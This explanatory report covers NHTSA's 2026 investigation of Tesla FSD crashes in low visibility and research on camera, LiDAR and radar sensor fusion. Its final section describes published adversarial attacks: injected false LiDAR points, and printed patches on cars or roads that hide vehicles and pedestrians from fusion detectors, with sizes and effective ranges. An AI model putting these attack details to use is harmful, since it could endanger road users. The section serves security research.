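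NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Bright light may not qualify either, because changing the exposure may be enough.

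A faster car needs an earlier warning. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour towards a stopped vehicle and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the average that Sato and colleagues assumed in their study of lane centring, the car covers 69 metres before the driver brakes and another 55 while braking on a dry road. The warning therefore has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed. With only one second of warning, the car would hit the obstacle before the driver braked.

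In glare, a driver who lowers the sun visor may see what the camera cannot, so a timely warning can prevent a crash. In dense fog, the driver may see little more than the camera does. A driver who can see only 50 metres ahead and needs 2.5 seconds to react can stop within that distance only if the car is travelling at about 51 kilometres per hour or less. At higher speeds, the car must slow down before the driver takes over, as well as give a warning.

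### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. It developed its degradation detection during this change and sent the new software to both existing and new cars. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, according to the agency's 2026 notice closing the first phase of its investigation.

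NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's responses. In each crash, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. If FSD had been tracking the vehicle, it had data on the vehicle's last position and speed and could have briefly treated it as still there. The disappearance of a vehicle that had not left the lane could also have indicated that the cameras were impaired. FSD had neither source of information if it never detected the vehicle.

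The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to its degradation detection. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it, which does not mean it would have prevented three crashes. Electrek takes this as an admission that the update would not have helped in the other six, but a lack of data about those crashes could also explain the count of three. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns cover both the original software and the updated version.

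There may also be more than nine relevant crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information. Several concern how Tesla trained two versions of its degradation detection, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how well they work. For each version, NHTSA asked for details including the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust, the threshold for triggering a response, and the number of correct and false detections.

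The threshold sets a trade-off between missed impairment and false warnings, as it does in an object detector. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false warnings, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real impairment. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed its separate inquiry into unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

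A correct detection is of little use if the driver does not notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and requested any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they implied that the system could do more than it can. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to take over when visibility falls.

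In the request that drew the most attention, NHTSA asked for the internal messages, technical reports and test records underlying "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document. Tesla had submitted it in response to the agency's first information request, sent on 5 November 2024. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

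The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly analyzes situations in which radar detects what cameras miss. That is a plausible guess based on the document's title, but the document might equally describe a few cases from before 2021, or an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected.

NHTSA also asked about "direct photon-counting", a camera improvement that Tesla announced on an earnings call in April 2025. As NHTSA reports it, Tesla claimed only that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the networks use the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for people to look at. Raw readings usually distinguish more levels of brightness, so they might help with an even veil of glare, but not with saturated pixels or dense fog. The agency asked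 for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have the update, and Tesla's view on whether it would have helped in each crash.

NHTSA also wants the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with its maximum distance for classifying an object and the accuracy of its speed measurements. These figures would show how fast a car could safely go in each condition. With half a second to react and firm braking on a dry road, a car can stop from about 92 kilometres per hour if it detects a stationary obstacle at 60 metres, and from about 62 if it detects it at 30 metres. The maximum distance is an optimistic measure, because a detector may find an object at that range only occasionally.

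### Tesla's reply

NHTSA originally gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer all 24 requests. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

| Subject of the request | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by driving mode | 12 August |
| Detection distances in fog, smoke and glare | 12 August |
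| Reasons for the softer 2024 alert | 12 August |
| Training data and error counts for degradation detection | 12 August |
| "Radar Saves Us" and the material behind it | 23 September |
| Test results for photon-counting | 23 September |
| Tests from before and after the removal of radar | 23 September |
| Data on each crash | 23 September |

By early December 2026, both deadlines had passed, but no answer from Tesla was public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. On 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article from a Chinese motoring account and labelled as AI-generated, still described the investigation as under way.

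Tesla may have replied without its answer being made public, because it has asked NHTSA to keep much of its evidence in this investigation confidential, and US law restricts what the agency can then publish. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) sought the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents, and a further request in March 2026 sought it for data on eight more reports. Tesla argued that publication would help competitors by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents.

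Tesla also marked all its answers to NHTSA's questions about its driverless taxis as confidential, including those about how the taxis cope with poor weather, according to InsideEVs. Dutch regulators kept FSD safety data secret after Tesla called it a trade secret, according to Jalopnik's *Dutch Regulators Keep FSD Data Secret On Tesla's Request* (2026).

### The case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that conflicting sensor readings make a car less safe. If the radar detects a stationary object where the camera shows an empty road, the software has to determine whether the echo comes from an overhead sign or from a stopped lorry that the camera has missed. The car will brake for signs if the software always follows the radar, but the radar adds nothing if the camera always overrides it.

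In private messages that Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published in 2025, Musk wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. But he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek later presented this as an admission that adding radar is safer, although Musk had said so only of high-resolution radar.

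The other argument for relying on cameras is that Tesla can train its networks on data from millions of cars, which no test fleet can match. This could help considerably with distribution shift, and a network may also learn from such data to detect when an image is too degraded to use, but more data cannot restore information that is missing from the image.

Tesla claims that radar would make FSD less safe, but it has not published a comparison of FSD with and without radar in poor visibility. 试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, changed how the system controls its speed in bad weather, and that owners described good results in fog. Slowing down is sensible in poor visibility, but a few owners' accounts are weak evidence that the car does so reliably.

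### The case for different kinds of sensor

Critics argue that a car should pair its cameras with sensors that don't fail in the same conditions. Glare does not affect radar, for example, and fog barely weakens it. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to dissuade Musk from removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek points out that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available, so the reason Musk gave for going without it no longer holds.

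Many Chinese carmakers add LiDAR as a safety backup, and 试驾备忘录 reports that it has become cheap enough for cars costing around 100,000 yuan. To support the practice, the article cites an expert at a company that sells LiDAR. LiDAR could help in some low-sun conditions, but radar is the more useful addition in fog.

Whether radar would have prevented the crashes NHTSA is investigating depends on details that are not public. A moving vehicle straight ahead is the easiest object for a car radar to track, and the radar measures its speed directly. If the lead vehicles that FSD lost were moving, even an old radar could probably have kept track of them. If they had stopped, it might have done no better than the radars on the Ford in the Philadelphia crash. Ordinary radar also has difficulty with a pedestrian who stands still or crosses the road, so it might not have prevented the one death in the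 investigation.

Musk's objection about conflicting sensors is much weaker if the car can detect when its cameras are impaired, because the software can then give the radar more weight. If a car with radar could not recognise glare, its software would still have to resolve conflicts between a radar echo and an image that seems to show an open road. Better detection of camera impairment would therefore help with or without radar. NHTSA has not alleged that the lack of radar is itself a defect, and Tesla might be able to satisfy the agency with a software update.

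### Why nine crashes cannot settle the dispute

It is hard to judge risk from nine crashes without knowing how far Teslas drove on FSD in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes in 10 million kilometres would be about one every 1.1 million kilometres, while nine in a billion would be about one every 111 million. Either rate would still need to be compared with the rates for human drivers and for cars with radar, since both also crash in these conditions.

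Comparing the nine crashes with Tesla's other crashes is not very useful. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving the company's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, but that total covers all conditions and includes the older Autopilot system. The nine drew NHTSA's attention because FSD was on and visibility was poor.

The mileage data NHTSA requested would only partly fill the gap. The agency asked for monthly totals by driving mode and model, but not by weather. The totals also start in July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash.

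Even if the exact mileage were known, the crash rate would be very uncertain, because there were only nine crashes. A fleet that averages anywhere from about 4 to 17 such crashes over the same distance could plausibly have had nine by chance. Suppose a fleet of similar cars with radar had driven equally far in the same conditions and crashed four times. The difference would be weak evidence that radar made the cars safer, because two equally safe fleets would split 13 crashes at least that unevenly about 27% of the time.

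A better test would run the same recorded or staged drives through versions of the system with and without radar, and count how often each version misses a vehicle or warns too late. Tesla may have done something similar when it removed radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation it did in reduced visibility before or after the change, and any comparisons between configurations. If Tesla claims confidentiality again, the results may not be made public.

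## How sensor fusion works and how much robustness it adds

Adding radar or LiDAR to a car's cameras improves perception only if the software combines their data well, so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. A poorly designed system can perform worse than its best sensor alone. Engineers can combine the data before a neural network detects objects, inside the network, or after separate networks have each produced bounding boxes.

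*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a scene in which a person and a pole look almost identical in the LiDAR point cloud but clearly different in the camera image. However, only the LiDAR measures their distance directly.

### Early fusion

Early fusion attaches camera data to the LiDAR points before detection. In the method of Vora and colleagues, an image network first gives every pixel a score for each class, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "background". The software then finds the pixel that matches each LiDAR point:

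pixel = M·T·(x, y, z)

T converts the point's position from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, and M projects it into the image. Both come from calibration, in which engineers measure each sensor's position, angle and optics. The software appends the pixel's scores to the point, and an ordinary LiDAR detector processes the result. The points on the pedestrian carry high pedestrian scores, so the detector can use these scores as well as shape to tell the person from the post.

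On nuScenes, this raised the mAP of an improved version of PointPillars from 40.1 to 46.4. The gain was only 1.9 points for cars, which have a distinctive shape, but 9.3 for pedestrians and 16.8 for traffic cones.

Early fusion discards most of the image because LiDAR points are sparse. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-beam LiDAR, less than 5% of the camera's features match a LiDAR point. A distant pedestrian who returns 12 points receives at most 12 sets of scores from the image, however sharp it is, and one who returns no points receives none.

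### Feature-level fusion

In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, and the software merges the networks' features before detecting any objects. Features are the numbers a network computes internally to describe edges, shapes and textures.

Liu and colleagues merge camera and LiDAR features in a map of the surroundings viewed from above. LiDAR features are easy to place on the map because every LiDAR point has a position. A camera feature has only a direction, so the network estimates its distance by assigning a probability to each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. For a feature on a pedestrian's coat, it might assign 50% to 25 metres, 20% each to 24.5 and 25.5 metres, and the rest to other distances. The software places a copy of the feature at each distance, multiplies it by the probability of that distance, and adds up the copies that fall in the same map cell,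 which is typically 0.4 metres wide. It then places the LiDAR and camera features for each cell side by side, and another network detects objects in the combined map. This method keeps features from the whole image, including the parts without LiDAR points.

Another approach uses attention, in which a network calculates how relevant each piece of data is and takes an average weighted by relevance. *TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that first proposes boxes, mainly from LiDAR data. It then projects the centre of each box into the camera image and collects image features from around that point, giving the most weight to the relevant ones. For the pedestrian's box, these should be features from the pixels that show the person, not the signpost.

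Adding camera data raised this detector's score from 60.0 to 65.6 mAP. The gain was 5.1 points for objects within 15 metres and 8.4 points for those beyond 30 metres, where LiDAR points are sparse.

### Late fusion

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and then matches the resulting boxes. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) projects each three-dimensional LiDAR box into the image and calculates its IoU with every camera box of the same class. A small network then gives the LiDAR box a new score based on the IoU, the two original scores and the box's distance from the LiDAR. If both detectors gave a pedestrian a score of 0.3 but their boxes match closely, the new score can be much higher. Both detectors run with very low confidence thresholds because fusion can only select among the boxes they output.

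The network keeps LiDAR boxes that have no matching camera box, since the camera may have missed the object. But every final box starts as a LiDAR box, so the method cannot add a pedestrian that only the camera detected.

Fusion helps less when the LiDAR detector is already good. Adding camera boxes raised SECOND's score on cars in KITTI from 72.6 to 78.5, but raised the stronger PV-RCNN's only from 80.3 to 80.7.

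The Apollo and Autoware driving platforms use late fusion, according to *Navigating Threats*. Late fusion is efficient and lets the detectors run in parallel, but the survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that it loses the richer information in each sensor's features. If the camera and LiDAR evidence is too faint for either detector to produce a box, late fusion has no boxes to match.

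### When calibration or timing drifts

If a knock turns the camera by one degree, its data shift sideways by 44 centimetres at a distance of 25 metres, which is almost the width of a person. In early fusion, nearly 90% of the pedestrian's LiDAR points would then get their scores from the background, and the signpost's points might get some of the pedestrian's scores.

On a map with 0.4-metre cells, the same error moves the camera features by about one cell. The network that processes the combined map can correct small offsets because it already has to handle inaccurate distance estimates. At 60 metres, the offset grows to more than a metre, which is harder to correct. Liu and colleagues also calculate in advance which cell each camera feature belongs to. This makes the method much faster but assumes that the calibration never changes.

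In late fusion, each detector's boxes stay correct, but the boxes from different detectors no longer line up. Khan and colleagues give the basic rule, which pairs two boxes if their IoU exceeds a threshold. A one-degree error lowers the IoU to 0.06 for a pedestrian half a metre wide, but only to 0.82 for a 4.5-metre-long car seen from the side. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore still pair the car's boxes but not the pedestrian's.

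Timing errors have similar effects. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a 50-millisecond error between the LiDAR and camera clocks misaligns their data by one degree. Software can correct for the car's own movement if it knows when each sensor took its reading, and Vora and colleagues do so on nuScenes. This correction does not account for the movement of other road users. A cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 25 centimetres in that time.

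Attention tolerates misalignment better than fixed point-to-pixel matching because it uses calibration only to choose which part of the image to search. When Bai and colleagues shifted the camera's assumed position by one metre, the accuracy of their attention-based detector fell by 0.5 points, while that of two detectors that tied each LiDAR point to a fixed pixel fell by 2.3 and 2.9 points.

Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found a larger difference between detectors when they moved the cameras slightly and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. MVX-Net, an early-fusion detector, fell from 61.0 to 50.8, while TransFusion fell only from 66.9 to 66.5. They also froze half of the frames from one sensor, so the detector received old data. TransFusion scored 65.9 with frozen camera frames but 33.4 with frozen LiDAR frames, which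 suggests it tolerates bad camera data partly because it makes little use of the camera.

### Accepting one sensor's report or requiring both

A car needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. Take a camera that misses 4% of objects and produces two false alarms an hour, and a LiDAR that misses 3% and produces one. If their errors are independent, the two simplest rules give these results:

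| Rule | Objects missed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 4% | 2 |
| LiDAR alone | 3% | 1 |
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 0.12% | 3 |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 6.88% | Almost none |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes the car miss more objects than it would with either sensor alone. The Tesla in the Williston crash used this kind of rule for emergency braking.

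Software that combines the sensors' confidence scores can make the car brake for either two moderately strong readings or one very strong one. Suppose one candidate box in a hundred contains a pedestrian, and each sensor's reading is 20 times as likely if a pedestrian is there as if not. One such reading raises the probability from 1% to 17%, and two raise it to 80%. This calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Pang and colleagues avoid that assumption by training their network on real pairs of boxes, but the network learns only how the errors are related in the training data.

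### Common-cause failures

One condition can disable several supposedly independent sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose dense fog occurs 2% of the time and makes both the camera and the LiDAR much worse, but their errors are still independent within each kind of weather.

| Conditions | Share of time | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
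| Clear | 98% | 4% | 3% | 0.12% |
| Dense fog | 2% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Overall | 100% | 5.12% | 3.94% | 0.72% |

The two sensors jointly miss 0.72% of objects, and 84% of these joint misses happen in fog. The joint rate is more than three times the 0.20% expected if the sensors' misses were independent, which is the product of their overall miss rates, 5.12% and 3.94%.

Improving a sensor's clear-weather performance therefore helps very little. If a better camera missed 2% of objects in clear conditions, the joint miss rate would fall from 0.72% to 0.66%. Adding a radar instead, one that independently misses 20% of objects in any weather, would reduce the rate to 0.14%, even though the radar is far worse than the other two sensors on a clear day. The car would also have to handle the radar's false alarms.

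Even the 0.72% may be too low, because the same objects tend to be difficult for both sensors. A distant pedestrian in a dark coat has little contrast against a dark background and returns little laser light. If the camera missed every object that the LiDAR missed in fog, both sensors would miss 50% of objects in fog, and the overall joint miss rate would be 1.12%.

Real fog is usually much rarer than in this example. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) reports that thick fog occurs in about 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that frequency, the overall joint rate would be 0.123%, almost the same as in clear weather, but the car would still miss 30% of objects in fog. A good average over all driving is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe in rare conditions.

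### Fusion in real fog

Bijelic and colleagues collected data over 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. They trained their networks only on clear-weather data and tested them in real fog, snow and rain. The fusion networks combined an ordinary camera, LiDAR, radar and a gated camera, which sends out a flash of infrared light and records only the light that returns after a set delay. The delay excludes most of the light that nearby fog scatters back. The scores are average precision (AP) for cars at moderate difficulty.

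| Network | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera only | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| LiDAR only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Simple fusion at the input | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Simple fusion just before the boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Repeated exchange of features | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
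| Repeated exchange, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, both simple fusion networks scored at least 9 points lower than the ordinary camera alone. They had learned from clear-weather data in which the sensors agreed, and they kept using the LiDAR data much as before when fog corrupted it. In KITTI-C's simulated fog, bad camera data similarly made LiDAR-camera detectors less accurate.

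The best network reduces this problem by estimating how much information each sensor provides in each part of the scene. It divides the data into small patches and calculates the entropy of each:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in the patch that have value i. The entropy is zero for a uniformly grey patch and rises as the pixel values become more varied. The network converts the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them. Random noise also has high entropy, so high entropy does not guarantee useful data.

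The weighting added 4.2 points in dense fog and 5.3 in clear weather, so its benefit was not specific to fog. The best network's advantage over the ordinary camera shrank from 9.8 points in clear weather to 3.2 in dense fog. Part of that remaining advantage may come from the gated camera, which few cars have.

The ordinary camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy scenes were easier, for example with fewer cars hiding one another. Comparisons between networks in the same weather are more reliable, but the networks processed all the data from the camera's viewpoint, which may have put LiDAR and radar at a disadvantage.

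### What happens when a sensor is lost

Yu and colleagues removed data from one sensor at a time to test whether the other could take over. In a real recording made in rain, a black car returned almost no LiDAR points while the white car next to it looked normal. One test imitated this by deleting all the LiDAR points from about half of the objects. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Sensors | All data | Only front camera left | LiDAR covers front half only | Half of objects lose LiDAR points | No LiDAR |
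|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.9 | 3.3 | – | – | – |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | – | 23.5 | 28.4 | 0 |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 31.6 | 19.5 | 21.3 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 64.4 | 29.3 | 34.6 | 0 |

All three fusion detectors scored zero without LiDAR, even though their cameras still worked. When the LiDAR covered only the front half of the scene, TransFusion lost 56% of its score and CenterPoint, which has no cameras, lost 59%. TransFusion's cameras still covered the other half of the scene but contributed little there.

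Yu and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a fusion detector that loses one sensor should perform as well as a detector built for the other sensor alone. DETR3D scored 34.9 with cameras only, so a fusion detector that scores zero without LiDAR falls far short. TransFusion meets the standard when it loses its cameras. In tests by Bai and colleagues, it scored 61.7 without images, compared with 60.0 for its LiDAR-only version. Two simpler fusion methods built on the same LiDAR detector scored 39.5 and 47.0 without images, so they performed worse after losing their cameras than the LiDAR detector did alone.

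### Training with missing sensors

A network can come to depend on one sensor because training rewards whatever reduces the average error. LiDAR measures distance directly, so a network can place most boxes well with LiDAR features and gains little from learning the harder task of estimating distance from images. If both sensors always work in the training data, training never penalises this dependence. TransFusion's training reinforces the dependence because the LiDAR part trains alone first and the image network stays fixed throughout.

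Sensor dropout counters this by randomly removing a sensor during training. *UniBEV* (2023) uses both LiDAR and camera data in half of the training steps, LiDAR alone in a quarter and the camera alone in a quarter. On average, the network therefore minimises:

½·L(both) + ¼·L(LiDAR) + ¼·L(camera)

L is the detection error using the sensors in brackets. A network that ignored the camera would do badly in a quarter of training steps, so the network has to learn to detect objects from images alone. Bijelic and colleagues also dropped sensors at random, which helped their network handle fog that was absent from its training data.

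Dropout works only if the model can produce bounding boxes from each sensor alone. When Yu and colleagues retrained MVX-Net on data with simulated faults, its average score under camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its score under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6. MVX-Net attaches image data to LiDAR points, so it can't use the image data where those points are missing.

Several of the same researchers then designed *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a detector whose camera branch needs no LiDAR data. It is separate from Liu's method of the same name. They report that, after training for LiDAR faults, it scored 15.7 to 28.9 points higher than earlier fusion detectors under simulated faults. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) trains separate decoders, the parts of the network that output boxes, for camera data,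 LiDAR data and both together. The network chooses one decoder for each possible object, so it can use the camera for a black car in the rain and both sensors for the white car beside it.

To avoid the expense of retraining a large detector, *ModalPatch* (2026) adds a module to detectors that are already trained. Its tests remove camera and LiDAR data independently, each with a probability of up to 50%. At the highest setting, both are missing in a quarter of frames. Independent losses are more like the effect of a loose cable than that of fog, which degrades both sensors together and usually leaves misleading data rather than none.

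### Weighting cameras, LiDAR and imaging radar by reliability

Some newer detectors combine cameras and LiDAR with imaging radar. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) convert each sensor's features into a common format and divide them into patches of the map. For each patch, attention assigns a weight to every sensor, which should be low if the sensor's data is degraded. To prepare the network for missing sensors, they trained it on all seven possible combinations of the three. This also raised its score on cars from 77.5 to 79.3 with every sensor working.

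The next table shows AP for cars in K-Radar, at a loose IoU threshold of 0.3. The same trained network produced every row.

| Sensors | All weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 47.3 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| LiDAR | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| LiDAR and radar | 77.3 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 76.4 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| All three | 79.3 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
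| All three, camera damaged | 77.6 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| All three, LiDAR damaged | 58.9 | 52.3 | 58.2 |

Radar adds the most in bad weather. Adding radar raised the LiDAR score by 4.3 points over all weather and by 10.9 points in heavy snow, although radar alone was much worse than LiDAR overall. The camera added almost nothing in sleet or snow, partly because its network was trained only on clear and overcast scenes.

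The network met Yu's standard in both tests with a damaged sensor. With damaged LiDAR, it scored 58.9, compared with 52.7 for the camera and radar alone. That is still 20 points below its normal score, because the other two sensors cannot replace LiDAR's precise positions. Even without damage, adding a second sensor did not always help. For buses and trucks, LiDAR scored 54.9 alone and 53.0 with the camera.

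*RAF* tests whether a network can learn to discount only the unreliable parts of an image. It adds a camera to two existing LiDAR-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each small area of the image. It then multiplies the camera features in that area by 0.2 + 0.8R, so features with zero reliability keep a fifth of their strength. The table gives AP for cars, with boxes compared in bird's-eye view.

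| Detector and camera view | LiDAR and radar | Camera added without weighting | Camera added with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, clear view | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR, partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR, fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, clear view | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF, partly blocked | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF, fully blocked | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

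Without weighting, 3D-LRF lost 13.4 points when the camera was fully blocked. Weighting removed almost all of that loss, and it made partly blocked images improve performance instead of reducing it.

The benefit of weighting depends on how the network learns the weights. When it learned them only from detection errors, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, because nothing in the training indicated which areas were unreliable. Training it with whole images labelled as clear or fully blocked taught it how closely camera features should match LiDAR and radar features of the same place. The network used this match to estimate each area's reliability, which raised the score to 80.2. Searching a small area around the expected pixel for the best match, to allow for calibration errors, raised it to 82.0.

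Processing images also takes time. On the same type of graphics card, L4DR with the weighted camera processed 4.2 frames per second, while Paek and Kong's network processed 13.5. A car at 60 kilometres per hour covers 4 metres between frames at the slower rate.

These results may not carry over to unfamiliar weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same types of weather for training and testing, whereas Bijelic's network was trained only on clear weather. Scores for the same method can also differ between research teams by as much as the gains they report. 3D-LRF scored 73.6 in Paek and Kong's list of results but 64.5 when the *RAF* team reproduced it, a larger difference than the 6.5 points that the weighted camera added. The K-Radar scores above also cover only vehicles, which are larger than pedestrians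 and usually return more LiDAR points and stronger radar echoes.

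## How attacks and faults defeat sensor fusion

An attacker who fools only one of a car's sensors usually makes its data conflict with data from the others. For example, false LiDAR points may appear 8 metres ahead, where the camera image shows empty road. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that simple attacks of this kind mostly failed. They added up to 200 false points to recorded KITTI scans, in patterns copied from partly hidden real cars. Against three of four camera-LiDAR fusion detectors, this generally created a false car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

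The protection that sensor fusion provides also depends on how the car combines detections. If the car accepts any object that either sensor reports, an attacker can create a false object by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a real one. If the car requires both sensors to agree, an attacker can hide a real object by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to create a false one.

### When one sensor outweighs the other

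Many fusion networks combine weighted features from each sensor instead of comparing finished lists of objects, so a large error in one sensor's features can outweigh correct data from the other. Suppose a network's evidence for a car is 0.3a + 0.7b, where a is the camera feature and b is the LiDAR feature. When a car is clearly visible, both features equal 1 and the total is 1. If the camera fails and a drops to 0, the total is 0.7, which may still be enough for a detection. But if a crafted pattern drives a to −3, the total is −0.2, even though the LiDAR feature is still 1.

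In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion detectors by digitally inserting patches into nuScenes camera images, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. They had full knowledge of each network. One patch, 1 metre square, covered part of the back of a car ahead. Another, 2 metres by 2.5, lay on the road 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The table gives the average confidence score for the patched car and, for the road patch, the mAP for all objects in the scene.

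| Detector | Target car's score, no patch | Target car's score, patch on it | mAP, no road patch | mAP, road patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.66 | 0.07 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.66 | 0.11 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| UVTR | 0.89 | 0.19 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.73 | 0.18 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 0.71 | 0.17 | 82.4 | 35.3 |
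| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.96 | 0.10 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

The patch on the car lowered the car's detection score by an average of 79% on the fusion detectors and by 90% on BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR, so fusion gave little protection. All the average scores fell below 0.3, the threshold Cheng and colleagues used for a valid detection. However, these averages do not show in how many frames the detectors missed the car.

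TransFusion's result is the most surprising, because Bai and colleagues had found that it lost only 3.9 points of mAP when it received no images. A detector that works well without a camera can therefore still fail when the camera supplies misleading data.

The road patch affected only the two detectors called BEVFusion, but it hid many kinds of nearby objects from them. In Liang's version, average precision (AP) for pedestrians fell from 99.0 to 24.2. Both versions process images with a transformer, so a pattern on the road can change the features computed for a person standing nearby. When the team retrained Liu's version with a conventional image network, the image regions most sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects.

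The road patch works only at short range. A larger version, 3 metres by 5, worked well up to 9 metres from the car but had almost no effect at 10. A car approaching at more than about 30 kilometres per hour would have to start braking before it came within 9 metres of the patch, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road. The patch is therefore most dangerous to a car pulling away from a stop or moving slowly.

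For a physical test, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed three volunteers near it with a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames, in which pedestrians had stood in similar positions, with these photographs. The volunteers' average score fell from 0.67 without the patch to 0.22 with it. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, but a flat sheet on the road would probably have changed the data little.

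An attacker might not need a patch if the detector depends mainly on LiDAR. The three fusion detectors that scored zero without LiDAR in Yu's tests would probably also miss an object whose LiDAR points an attacker had removed with a laser, even if the camera had a clear view of it. Late fusion is less exposed to attacks on the camera because a patch changes the camera's boxes but not the LiDAR's, though Cheng and colleagues did not test late fusion.

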